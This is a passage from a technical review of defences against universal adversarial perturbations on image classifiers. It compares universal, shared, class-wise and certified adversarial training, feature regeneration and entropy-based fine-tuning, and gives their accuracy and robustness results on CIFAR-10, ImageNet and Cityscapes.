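- Universal risk is the average loss under the worst single pattern: max over δ of E[ L(x + δ, y) ].
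- Per-image adversarial risk is the average loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation: E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each risk is simply an error rate.

Expected risk is at most universal risk, because an attacker can always choose δ = 0, which leaves the images unchanged, and the worst pattern produces an average loss at least as high. Universal risk is at most per-image adversarial risk, because the loss on each image under any fixed pattern cannot exceed the loss under the worst perturbation for that image. The same is therefore true of the average losses, and this holds for every fixed pattern, including the worst one.

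Expected risk, universal risk and per-image adversarial risk can differ greatly. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly. One perturbation makes it misclassify only the first image, another makes it misclassify only the second, and no perturbation makes it misclassify both. Its expected risk is 0, its universal risk is 1/2 and its per-image adversarial risk is 1.

Because of this ordering, requiring resistance to UAPs rules out no more networks than requiring resistance to per-image perturbations, so the most accurate network that meets the UAP requirement is at least as accurate as the best one that meets the per-image requirement. The loss of accuracy may therefore be smaller, but it could also be the same, since one network could be the best in both cases. Accuracy can still fall, as in the earlier linear example with a coarse feature, where full resistance to universal shifts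 lowered it by at least 4.7 points.

The ordering also means that accuracy under the worst UAP cannot exceed clean accuracy. If a network's accuracy under the worst UAP matched an ordinary network's clean accuracy, resistance at that budget would require no loss of accuracy.

### Training against one evolving pattern

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, looks for weights w that keep the universal risk low:

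minimise over w: max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Every change to the weights changes the worst pattern, and computing a new UAP from scratch after each change would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single pattern throughout training and improve it a little at a time:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and add the current δ to all of them.
2. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on these images.
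3. With the new weights, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ. Add ε to each value of δ where the gradient is positive, and subtract ε where it is negative.
4. Clip δ to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

They repeated this 80,000 times on CIFAR-10, which took about twice as long as ordinary training. The size of the step in δ mattered. When they moved δ in proportion to the gradient instead, the pattern barely raised the loss during training, and the finished network was still relatively vulnerable.

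The table shows their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. They also tried updating δ with ADAM, a standard optimiser.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under UAP | Accuracy under per-image PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.21% |
| Universal, ADAM steps | 94.28% | 91.6% | 2.57% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
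| Per-image, one gradient step | 91.42% | 51.0% | 0.0% |

Universal training with sign steps lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised accuracy under UAPs by more than 80 points. Per-image training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. The PGD-trained network was also less accurate under UAPs than the universally trained one, but only because its clean accuracy was lower. The UAP lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

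The universally trained networks are still easy to fool with per-image perturbations, under which even the better one classifies only 17.21% of images correctly. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy under UAP, although their accuracies under per-image attack differ by a factor of almost seven. A network can evidently learn to resist UAPs and still use many non-robust features, as long as no single pattern disturbs those features on most images.

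Per-image perturbations also transferred unevenly between the networks. The universally trained network was still 90.0% accurate on perturbations computed for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 22.0% on perturbations computed for the universally trained one. This would be expected if the universally trained network had stopped using some of the ordinary network's fragile features but still used others.

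Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet, a fairly small network by later standards, on the full ImageNet dataset with ε = 10. They also tried a faster variant of their method that computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in a single pass and takes barely longer than ordinary training.

| Training of AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under UAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
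| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, cheaper variant | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The 6.9-point loss is about an eighth of the ordinary network's accuracy, much more than on CIFAR-10. A larger network may lose less. A universally trained ResNet-101 had 74.43% accuracy under UAP, compared with 7.23% for an ordinary one. Shafahi and colleagues do not give the universally trained network's clean accuracy, but it was presumably at least 74%. An ordinary ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design, reached 76.8% in their tests, so the loss was probably no more than two or three points.

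### Sharing a perturbation among a group of images

Mummadi and colleagues question whether a pattern that changes only once per step can keep up with the network's weights. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch:

1. Split the batch into groups of s images.
2. For each group, use a few steps of PGD to find one perturbation that raises the group's average loss.
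3. Add this perturbation to every image in the group and update the weights, giving some weight to the loss on clean images as well.

With s = 1, this is per-image training. Larger groups bring it closer to universal training, because a perturbation that must work on 64 images can exploit less of what is particular to each. Merging two groups forces the attacker to use the same perturbation for both, so the risk falls or stays the same, but never drops below the universal risk. Training on groups therefore still guards against UAPs but is less demanding than per-image training. It also takes no longer, since the PGD steps process the same number of images however they are grouped. An epoch took 189 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 3,000 for two earlier defences that built UAPs with DeepFool.

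Mummadi and colleagues measured resistance by searching for the smallest ε at which a UAP makes the network misclassify 75% of images. These are some of their results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| Groups of 64 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| Groups of 64 | 91.62% | 38.1 |
| Groups of 64 | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| Per-image | 91.77% | 30.6 |
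| Per-image | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| Per-image | 64.15% | 95.6 |

The budget an attacker needed rose by half with no loss of clean accuracy, and nearly tripled with a loss of 3.3 points. Per-image training did almost as well. The network in the second-to-last row trained only on perturbations of ε = 4, but a UAP had to be almost ten times that size to cause 75% errors.

The same experiment on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes used a wide residual network with 77.57% clean accuracy. Training with perturbations shared across groups of 32 images raised the necessary ε from 8.4 to 15.0 with almost no loss of accuracy (77.41%), or to 25.64 with a loss of about five points (72.74%). Training with a separate perturbation for each image reached 23.90 at 71.84% accuracy, so sharing perturbations helped only slightly here.

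The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues makes the strongest claim about this trade-off, that any gain in robustness must reduce accuracy. The gains without a loss of accuracy contradict it. But the comparison slightly favours the defence, because the researchers started from the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for another 65 epochs on perturbed images, which may have hidden a small loss. The measurements are also noisy. In one series with per-image training, increasing the training budget from 22 to 26 lowered the measured resistance from 93 to 64. The CIFAR-10 attacks used only 512 test images, and the best results come from among 36 combinations of settings, so some of them are probably partly due to luck.

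The ε needed for 75% errors is also a poor measure of how well a network resists faint patterns. A network could lose half its accuracy at ε = 10 and still not reach 75% errors until ε = 40. At the largest budgets, the UAP hid a picture of a cat so well that even people could not recognise it. A classifier can hardly resist such a pattern, so the steep loss of accuracy at that end of the table is weak evidence for the claim that training for resistance lowers accuracy.

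Training also changed the appearance and effects of UAPs. On CIFAR-10, UAPs for the ordinary network resembled fine noise, while those for the more resistant networks had larger, object-like shapes. On ImageNet, an untargeted UAP made the ordinary network assign nearly all images to the same wrong class, but networks trained to resist UAPs spread their errors over many classes. Jetley and colleagues had used ordinary networks to predict that resistance reduces accuracy, and Mummadi and colleagues suggest re-examining that prediction on defended networks.

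### Resistance when every pixel needs a label

Mummadi and colleagues also tested their method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which a network must label every pixel as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The ordinary network scored 49.3%. The attacker's goal was to find a single pattern that would make the network output the same fixed street scene for every image. The attack counted as successful if 95% of pixels matched that scene.

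They chose training settings that brought the score on clean images down to about 45% for both kinds of training.

| Training | ε for a targeted UAP | ε for an untargeted UAP | ε for a per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Per-image | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Groups of 5 | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Shared training and per-image training both lost about four points, but shared training gave almost twice as much resistance to UAPs and only about half as much resistance to per-image attacks. The researchers' explanation is that a per-image perturbation can add parts of the target scene and also weaken edges already in the image. A UAP cannot erase edges because the attacker does not know where they will be, so it has to add stronger parts of the target scene. Networks trained on shared perturbations therefore mainly learn to ignore added structure.

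This explanation fits the content claim, and the targeted UAP for the network with shared training shows parts of the target scene. But an attack that has to produce a particular scene might be expected to contain parts of it, and the researchers tested these UAPs on only 16 images.

### One pattern for each class

A single UAP affects some classes more than others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, computed one for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell for every class except birds. Training a network against one UAP at a time does little to improve its robustness on the classes that UAP doesn't affect.

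They therefore keep a separate pattern for each class during training and add to each image the pattern for its true class. Training updates the weights and patterns together, as in the variant of universal training that needs less compute. A real attacker could not choose patterns this way, because that would require knowing the class of every image in advance. The risk under a class-wise attacker is higher than under a universal one and lower than under a per-image one.

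The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under UAP, with ε = 8. Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of universal training. ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Per-image | Universal | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
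| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8 / 49.0 | – | 89.8 / 80.2 | 89.2 / 85.0 |
| ImageNet-10, wide ResNet | 97.6 / 49.6 | – | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

On CIFAR-10, class-wise training lowers the wide network's clean accuracy by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training, and a UAP then lowers accuracy by only another 0.1 points, to 94.8%. No other experiment here comes as close to resistance without a loss of accuracy. Per-image training lowers the same network's clean accuracy by 9.4 points.

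### Why the loss differs between datasets

Class-wise training lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 to 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 to 6.6 on ImageNet-10. The number of classes cannot fully explain these differences, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 both have ten.

The amount of training data may affect how much accuracy is lost. The loss is smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, compared with about 1,300 for ImageNet and 500 for CIFAR-100. More data should reduce the loss if networks have too few examples to learn robust substitutes for fragile features, but not if no adequate substitutes exist. None of these studies varied only the number of training images, so they don't show which explanation is right. The datasets also differ in image size and in how similar their classes are. The ImageNet-10 figures are less certain than the others because ImageNet has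 only 50 validation images per class. If Benz and colleagues used those, a loss of 3.6 points amounts to 18 images.

Some of the loss may come from the training method itself. Per-image adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy in 2025, and researchers commonly blame hard adversarial examples that the network has not learned well enough. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) argues instead that training pushes the network too far on these examples and damages its decision boundary. If so, a better training method could recover some of the accuracy without more data. The paper does not study UAPs, but universal training requires the network to fit fewer perturbations and might cause less of this damage.

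### Guaranteed resistance costs much more

A network that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one, so certified training aims to produce networks whose resistance a program can prove. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced CITRUS, the first certified training method for UAPs.

The proofs use intervals. For a box containing every image within a certain distance of the original, the program calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is higher than the upper bound on every other class's logit, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. The intervals become wider than necessary as they pass through the layers. Training a network to keep them narrow restricts it more than resistance alone would require, which reduces its accuracy.

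CITRUS limits the problem by training on several small boxes for each image instead of one large one:

1. For each image in a batch of five, use PGD to find a perturbation that fools the network.
2. Add to each image the perturbations found for the other four, but not its own.
3. Draw a small box around each result and calculate the intervals.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network is right even in the worst case within these boxes.

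An image's own perturbation matters for a UAP only if it also fools the network on other images, so the method leaves it out. To test a finished network, Xu and Singh divided the test images into groups of five and calculated a limit on how many images in each group a single pattern could make the network misclassify. The resulting certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under UAP. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8:

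| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Certified, per-image (TAPS) | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation | 50.24% | 40.06% |

The universally trained network's accuracy under the worst UAP could be anywhere between the 0.87% bound and the roughly 92% measured under attack. A low bound is unsurprising for a network that remains vulnerable to per-image attacks, because the intervals are loose and each group of five images can face a different pattern, which gives the attacker more freedom than a true UAP has.

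Certified resistance clearly comes with a large loss of accuracy. The gap of about 30 points is not due to training alone, because CITRUS used a seven-layer network, while the clean accuracies of the first three networks match those that Shafahi and colleagues and Benz and colleagues reported for wide residual networks. But CITRUS reached 83.45% when the budget was only ε = 2, so raising the budget to 8 lowered its accuracy by 20 points.

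It is hard to tell how much of this loss is unavoidable. Leaving out each image's own perturbation raised clean accuracy by 13 points and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.2 points, so most of the accuracy loss in the stricter version brought almost no additional certified resistance to UAPs. Tighter intervals might recover more of the lost accuracy.

### How strong were the attacks?

A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. For the training methods described here, this means computing a new UAP for the trained network with full access to its weights. Shafahi et al., Mummadi et al. and Benz et al. all did this.

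Some other defences have not met this standard. One places a second network in front of the classifier to remove UAPs from images. Mummadi and colleagues object that its designers assumed an attacker who does not know about the extra network. Shafahi and colleagues point out that informed attackers have easily defeated similar defences against per-image perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried training on a fixed set of precomputed UAPs. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, this helped only marginally, probably because the network learned to resist just those patterns.

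Even an attack on the finished network can be too weak to measure its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues trained one network on per-image perturbations from a single gradient step. Its accuracy was 91.42% on clean images and 95.2% under that same attack, but 0.0% under PGD. Their universally trained network had 93.29% accuracy under the original DeepFool-based UAP, which would suggest almost perfect resistance, but 91.8% under their own attack.

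The attacks in different studies are also hard to compare. Benz and colleagues' UAPs reduced an ordinary wide residual network's accuracy to 20.2%, while Shafahi and colleagues' UAPs reduced a similar network's to 9.2% at the same budget. A stronger attack might therefore reduce the 94.8% for class-wise training. But networks given universal training scored lower in Benz and colleagues' tests (89.8%) than in the original ones, so Benz and colleagues' attack was not obviously weaker against trained networks.

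The choice of measure can also hide weaknesses. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, designed UAPs that still work after small rotations, shifts and brightness changes, and trained a VGG16 on them. The network reached 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 12 minutes of training, compared with 83.5% after 48 minutes of per-image training. Only 0.4% of randomly transformed UAPs succeeded against it, compared with 0.2% against the network with per-image training. But a UAP counted as successful only if it changed more than 60% of labels, so one that changed half of them counted as a failure. Xu and Singh describe the experiment as preliminary.

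A better attack would lower the reported accuracy under UAP but leave clean accuracy unchanged. The loss of one to two points on CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly certain, but how much resistance the training provides remains an open question. For Shafahi and colleagues' network, the ordering of the risks gives only loose bounds. Its accuracy under the worst UAP is at most 91.8% and at least its accuracy under the worst per-image attack, which is itself at most 17.21%.

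## Can a model keep the exploited features and still resist universal perturbations?

A classifier can apparently keep most of the features that UAPs exploit and still resist many UAPs, if it responds to those features differently. The best evidence comes from defences that leave the original network's weights unchanged and correct its internal signals, which lowers clean accuracy by about two points or less. But attackers regain some success when they compute new UAPs for the defended model, and few experiments directly check which features the model still uses.

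### Repairing the outputs of vulnerable filters

A convolutional filter's output changes by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights if no input value changes by more than ε. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) used this limit to rank the filters in each layer by vulnerability. In the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the ranking agreed well with how much a UAP disturbed each filter.

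Borkar and colleagues then added a UAP to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and removed its effect from the outputs of the most vulnerable half of the first-layer filters. Accuracy rose from 10% to 56% for CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% for GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% for VGG-16, in each case within two points of clean accuracy. Most of the damage therefore passes through that half of the filters. They call this masking, but they did not switch off any filters, so the test did not measure how accurate the network would be without the vulnerable ones.

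Masking also requires the clean image, which a deployed network does not have. The actual defence, selective feature regeneration, therefore learns to estimate the clean outputs:

1. Rank the filters in up to six layers and select the most vulnerable half of each layer.
2. Pass the outputs of these filters through a small added network, called a regeneration unit, and leave the other outputs alone.
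3. Train only the regeneration units, on both clean and attacked images, so that the whole network predicts the correct label.

Computing UAPs is slow, so the researchers computed 25 for each network and mixed them at random to make 2,000 for training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under new UAPs with ε = 10, computed for the original networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy, original | Under UAP, original | Under UAP, with regeneration | Clean accuracy, with regeneration (estimated) |
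|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | 56% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 58% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | 66% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% | 79% |

The estimates in the last column come from what Borkar and colleagues call restoration accuracy, which is the accuracy on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images divided by the original network's clean accuracy. For ResNet-152 it was 98.2%, so the accuracies on clean and attacked images averaged 77.6%. Since accuracy under UAP was 76.1%, clean accuracy must have been about 79%.

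These results count against the idea that a network has to give up the exploited features. The later layers are frozen, so they still depend on the kinds of signals they learned to use in ordinary training. A regeneration unit receives only the disturbed outputs, so much of the original information must survive in them. In the examples shown, the repaired outputs keep the details of the object and lose most of the UAP's pattern. However, the training rewards correct labels rather than exact copies of the clean outputs, so a unit could discard some features the network doesn't need.

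The defence also works under conditions it wasn't trained on. At ε = 25, CaffeNet's restoration score implies an accuracy of about 40% under universal perturbations, compared with 2% for the undefended network.

An attacker with full access to the regeneration units does better. Against CaffeNet, the original UAP algorithm reached a fooling rate of 42%, even though the researchers had trained the defence further on UAPs computed against it. On ResNet-152, a gradient-based UAP computed for the defended network reduced accuracy only to 73.1%, almost the same as the 72.7% reported for shared adversarial training, which changes all of a network's weights.

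### Removing the pattern from the image

An earlier defence tries to remove the UAP before the image reaches the classifier. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, placed a second network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of a frozen classifier. They trained it on clean and attacked images so that the classifier would give both versions the label it had given the clean one. A separate detector checks whether the rectifier's change looks like a UAP. If it does, the classifier receives the rectified image, and otherwise it receives the unrectified one. The detector is useful because rectifying clean images sometimes lowers accuracy by 1–2%.

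On an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, GoogLeNet with this defence kept up to 97.5% of its clean accuracy. As with regeneration, the classifier's features did not change. But the rectifier seems to have learned what particular UAPs look like. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that it performed very poorly against UAPs from a method it had not trained on, and that simple image transformations worked better. Borkar and colleagues found the same weakness on CaffeNet, where the rectifier's restoration score against one type of UAP absent from its training was 66.0%, slightly below the 67.0% for no defence.

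Akhtar and colleagues suggest keeping the rectifier secret. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows it can follow gradients through both the rectifier and the classifier, although they expect the detector to catch stronger patterns more easily. When Borkar and colleagues gave an attacker this access, the fooling rate on CaffeNet was 87%, close to the 90% without a defence. Their test appears to leave out the detector, but the result still supports the objection that an added component protects a model mainly from attackers who do not know about it. Regeneration units are also added components, and they held up better partly because their designers had trained them against informed attacks.

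### Stopping a few features from dominating

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, cite the hypothesis that UAPs amplify features essential to a model's performance as a reason why defending against them is hard. Their method changes the network's weights but adds no components. It starts from a measurement of how evenly the neurons in a layer respond to an image. They apply softmax to the layer's outputs, which turns them into shares p_k that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

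H = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy is high when many neurons have similar shares and low when a few have most of the total. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, images with and without a targeted UAP had similar entropies. In the deep layers, attacked images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the UAP alone. In one test, entropy averaged 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for attacked images. If all active neurons had equal shares, these values would correspond to about 1,200 and 280 neurons. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features from the UAP dominate the prediction, which agrees with the logit comparisons by Zhang and colleagues.

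Democratic Training fine-tunes the network with at most 5% of its training images. For each batch, it computes small perturbations that lower the entropy of a deep layer as far as possible, then adjusts the weights to minimise

α × loss on the low-entropy images + (1 − α) × loss on the clean images

where α sets the balance between resistance and clean accuracy. The method never computes a UAP. To classify a low-entropy image correctly, the network has to rely less on the few features that dominate it.

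The researchers tested seven networks on five datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), EuroSAT (satellite images) and ASL Alphabet (hand signs). They attacked each network with eight targeted UAPs. The last column gives the success rate of new UAPs computed for the fine-tuned networks.

| Network and dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy under UAP, before and after | Change in clean accuracy | Success of new UAPs |
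|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 13.4% / 61.7% | −2 points | 11.5% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% / 43.1% | −4 | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 19.5% / 54.9% | −3 | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, ASL Alphabet | 99.7% | 0.4% | 3.5% / 89.4% | −2 | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 5.9% / 71.5% | −1 | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 78.4% | 4.8% | 23.6% / 78.6% | −1 | 36.9% |
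| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | 15.4% / 86.0% | −3 | – |

On average, attack success fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. The new UAPs, which are the fairer test, succeeded on 23.6% of images. That rate excludes errors that miss the target class. With all errors counted, the new UAPs lowered average accuracy to 48.6%, about 30 points below the fine-tuned networks' clean accuracy. Untargeted UAPs still changed 30% of labels on average, and 56% for VGG19, even though the researchers seem to have computed them for the original networks.

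In the same study, TRADES, a form of per-image adversarial training, reduced attack success to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Selective feature regeneration, another defence, reduced attack success to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but accuracy under universal perturbations was only 46.8%.

Another experiment casts doubt on the entropy explanation. Sun and colleagues computed UAPs for the ResNet-50 that also had to keep the deep layer's entropy high. One of these UAPs kept the entropy at 7.07, almost the same as for clean images, and succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for an attack without this restriction. Low entropy therefore often accompanies UAPs but isn't necessary for them to work. The fine-tuned network also resisted the high-entropy UAPs, so the training must have changed something more general than the network's response to low-entropy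 images.

Fine-tuning also appears to have changed how the networks represent ordinary images. The average gap in entropy between clean and attacked images fell from 16.7% to 0.2%. In the ResNet-50, the entropy of attacked images rose to about 7.4, above the original value for clean images, so the entropy of clean images probably rose as well. This would be consistent with the network basing its decisions on more features. But entropy does not show which features the network uses, so the network could have weakened its response to the dominant features or replaced some of them.

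### Making images respond to different patterns

A network can also resist UAPs if each image remains sensitive to small changes but different images are sensitive to different ones. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix that contains the slope of every logit with respect to every input value. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by about J(x)δ, and the size of this change is limited by

‖J(x)δ‖₂ ≤ ‖J(x)‖_F × ‖δ‖₂

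where ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives limits on the strength of UAPs from the Jacobians of many inputs. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty for large slopes to the training loss, so that small changes to the input have less effect.

For a UAP, the direction of the slopes matters as well as their size. Suppose the gradient of some class's logit has length 1 for each of 100 images. If all the gradients point the same way, a perturbation of length ε can raise the logit by ε on every image. If they are at right angles, a shared perturbation can raise all 100 logits by at most ε/10 each, while a per-image perturbation can raise any one of them by ε. The network in the second case is just as sensitive to its features, but no single pattern can exploit them on many images.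 The robust network that Frei and colleagues constructed uses a similar principle, since each of its neurons responds to only one cluster of inputs.

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the penalty increased robustness to UAPs by up to four times while maintaining performance on clean inputs. The network may be using its features in a more image-specific way, but the gain could also come solely from its outputs being less sensitive to input changes. Unchanged clean performance also doesn't show that a network kept the same features, since the MNIST networks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could replace low-frequency features with almost no loss of accuracy.

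### What a fixed pattern can add but not erase

Mummadi and colleagues say they got their street-scene results because a UAP can only add structure to an image, whereas a per-image perturbation can also erase it. In their example, the per-image perturbation added vegetation from the target scene and weakened the edges of windowsills, but the UAP could not weaken those edges.

A small example shows why a fixed perturbation cannot easily erase a feature. Suppose a network detects an edge when an image's component along some pattern is above 2 or below −2. Half of the images have a component of +3, because the light side is on the left, and half have −3. A UAP that subtracts 2 hides the edge in the first half (+1) but strengthens it in the second (−5). A per-image attacker can hide the edge in every image by subtracting 2 from the first group and adding 2 to the second. If edges also vary in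 position, a UAP hides even fewer of them.

A network can therefore resist UAPs and still rely on features that a per-image attacker could erase. This would explain why Shafahi and colleagues' universally trained network resisted UAPs but remained easy to fool with per-image perturbations. It may also explain why training against UAPs reduces accuracy less than training against per-image perturbations, since the network only has to learn to discount added structure and can keep using fragile details of the original image.

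The distinction has limits. A UAP can erase a feature that has the same sign and position in most images of a class. In the linear example, subtracting 0.06 from every input value reverses the evidence for the +1 class without adding anything that depends on position. Added structure can also hide evidence by cluttering the image, and some untargeted UAPs lower the score of the correct class without strongly favouring another. Mummadi and colleagues offer their account only as a possible explanation and illustrate it with a single street scene.

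### What UAPs for defended models look like

If a defended model no longer responds to faint patterns but still uses the visible features of a class, a UAP that fools it should contain more visible structure. The evidence seems contradictory at first. Shafahi and colleagues found that UAPs for their most resistant networks had little geometric structure, while those for ordinary and weakly defended networks had clear textures. Mummadi and colleagues found object-like shapes on CIFAR-10 and visible parts of the target scene in street images.

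The size of the UAPs probably explains most of this difference. Shafahi and colleagues limited perturbations to ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 for ImageNet, and the attacks on their best networks mostly failed. A failed attack doesn't necessarily show which features could fool the network. Mummadi and colleagues raised the limit until the attack succeeded, which took an ε of about 112 for the targeted attack on their street-scene network.

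Shafahi and colleagues' images support this explanation. When they computed large per-image perturbations for a universally trained network, the attacked images showed recognisable features of another class. The same kind of perturbation for an ordinary network looked mostly like random noise. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network they tested responded to a universal pattern only when they computed the pattern for that network with a much larger budget.

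The task also affects whether a perturbation contains object-like shapes. An attack that must make a network output a particular street scene is likely to include parts of that scene, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier can use any pattern that causes errors. But the CIFAR-10 attacks were untargeted and still produced object-like shapes, so the task cannot fully explain them.

The training method also affects what a network's UAPs look like. On ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues found that UAPs for networks with per-image training resembled fine noise, while those for networks with shared training became much smoother as the training budget grew. These networks had trained only on attacked images, and causing 75% errors in the most resistant one in each group took an ε of about 32 or 33, so the size of the UAP does not seem to explain the difference. Networks with similar resistance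 can evidently remain vulnerable to different patterns. Computing UAPs with much larger budgets for Shafahi and colleagues' networks would show whether universal training also leaves a network vulnerable mainly to visible class features.
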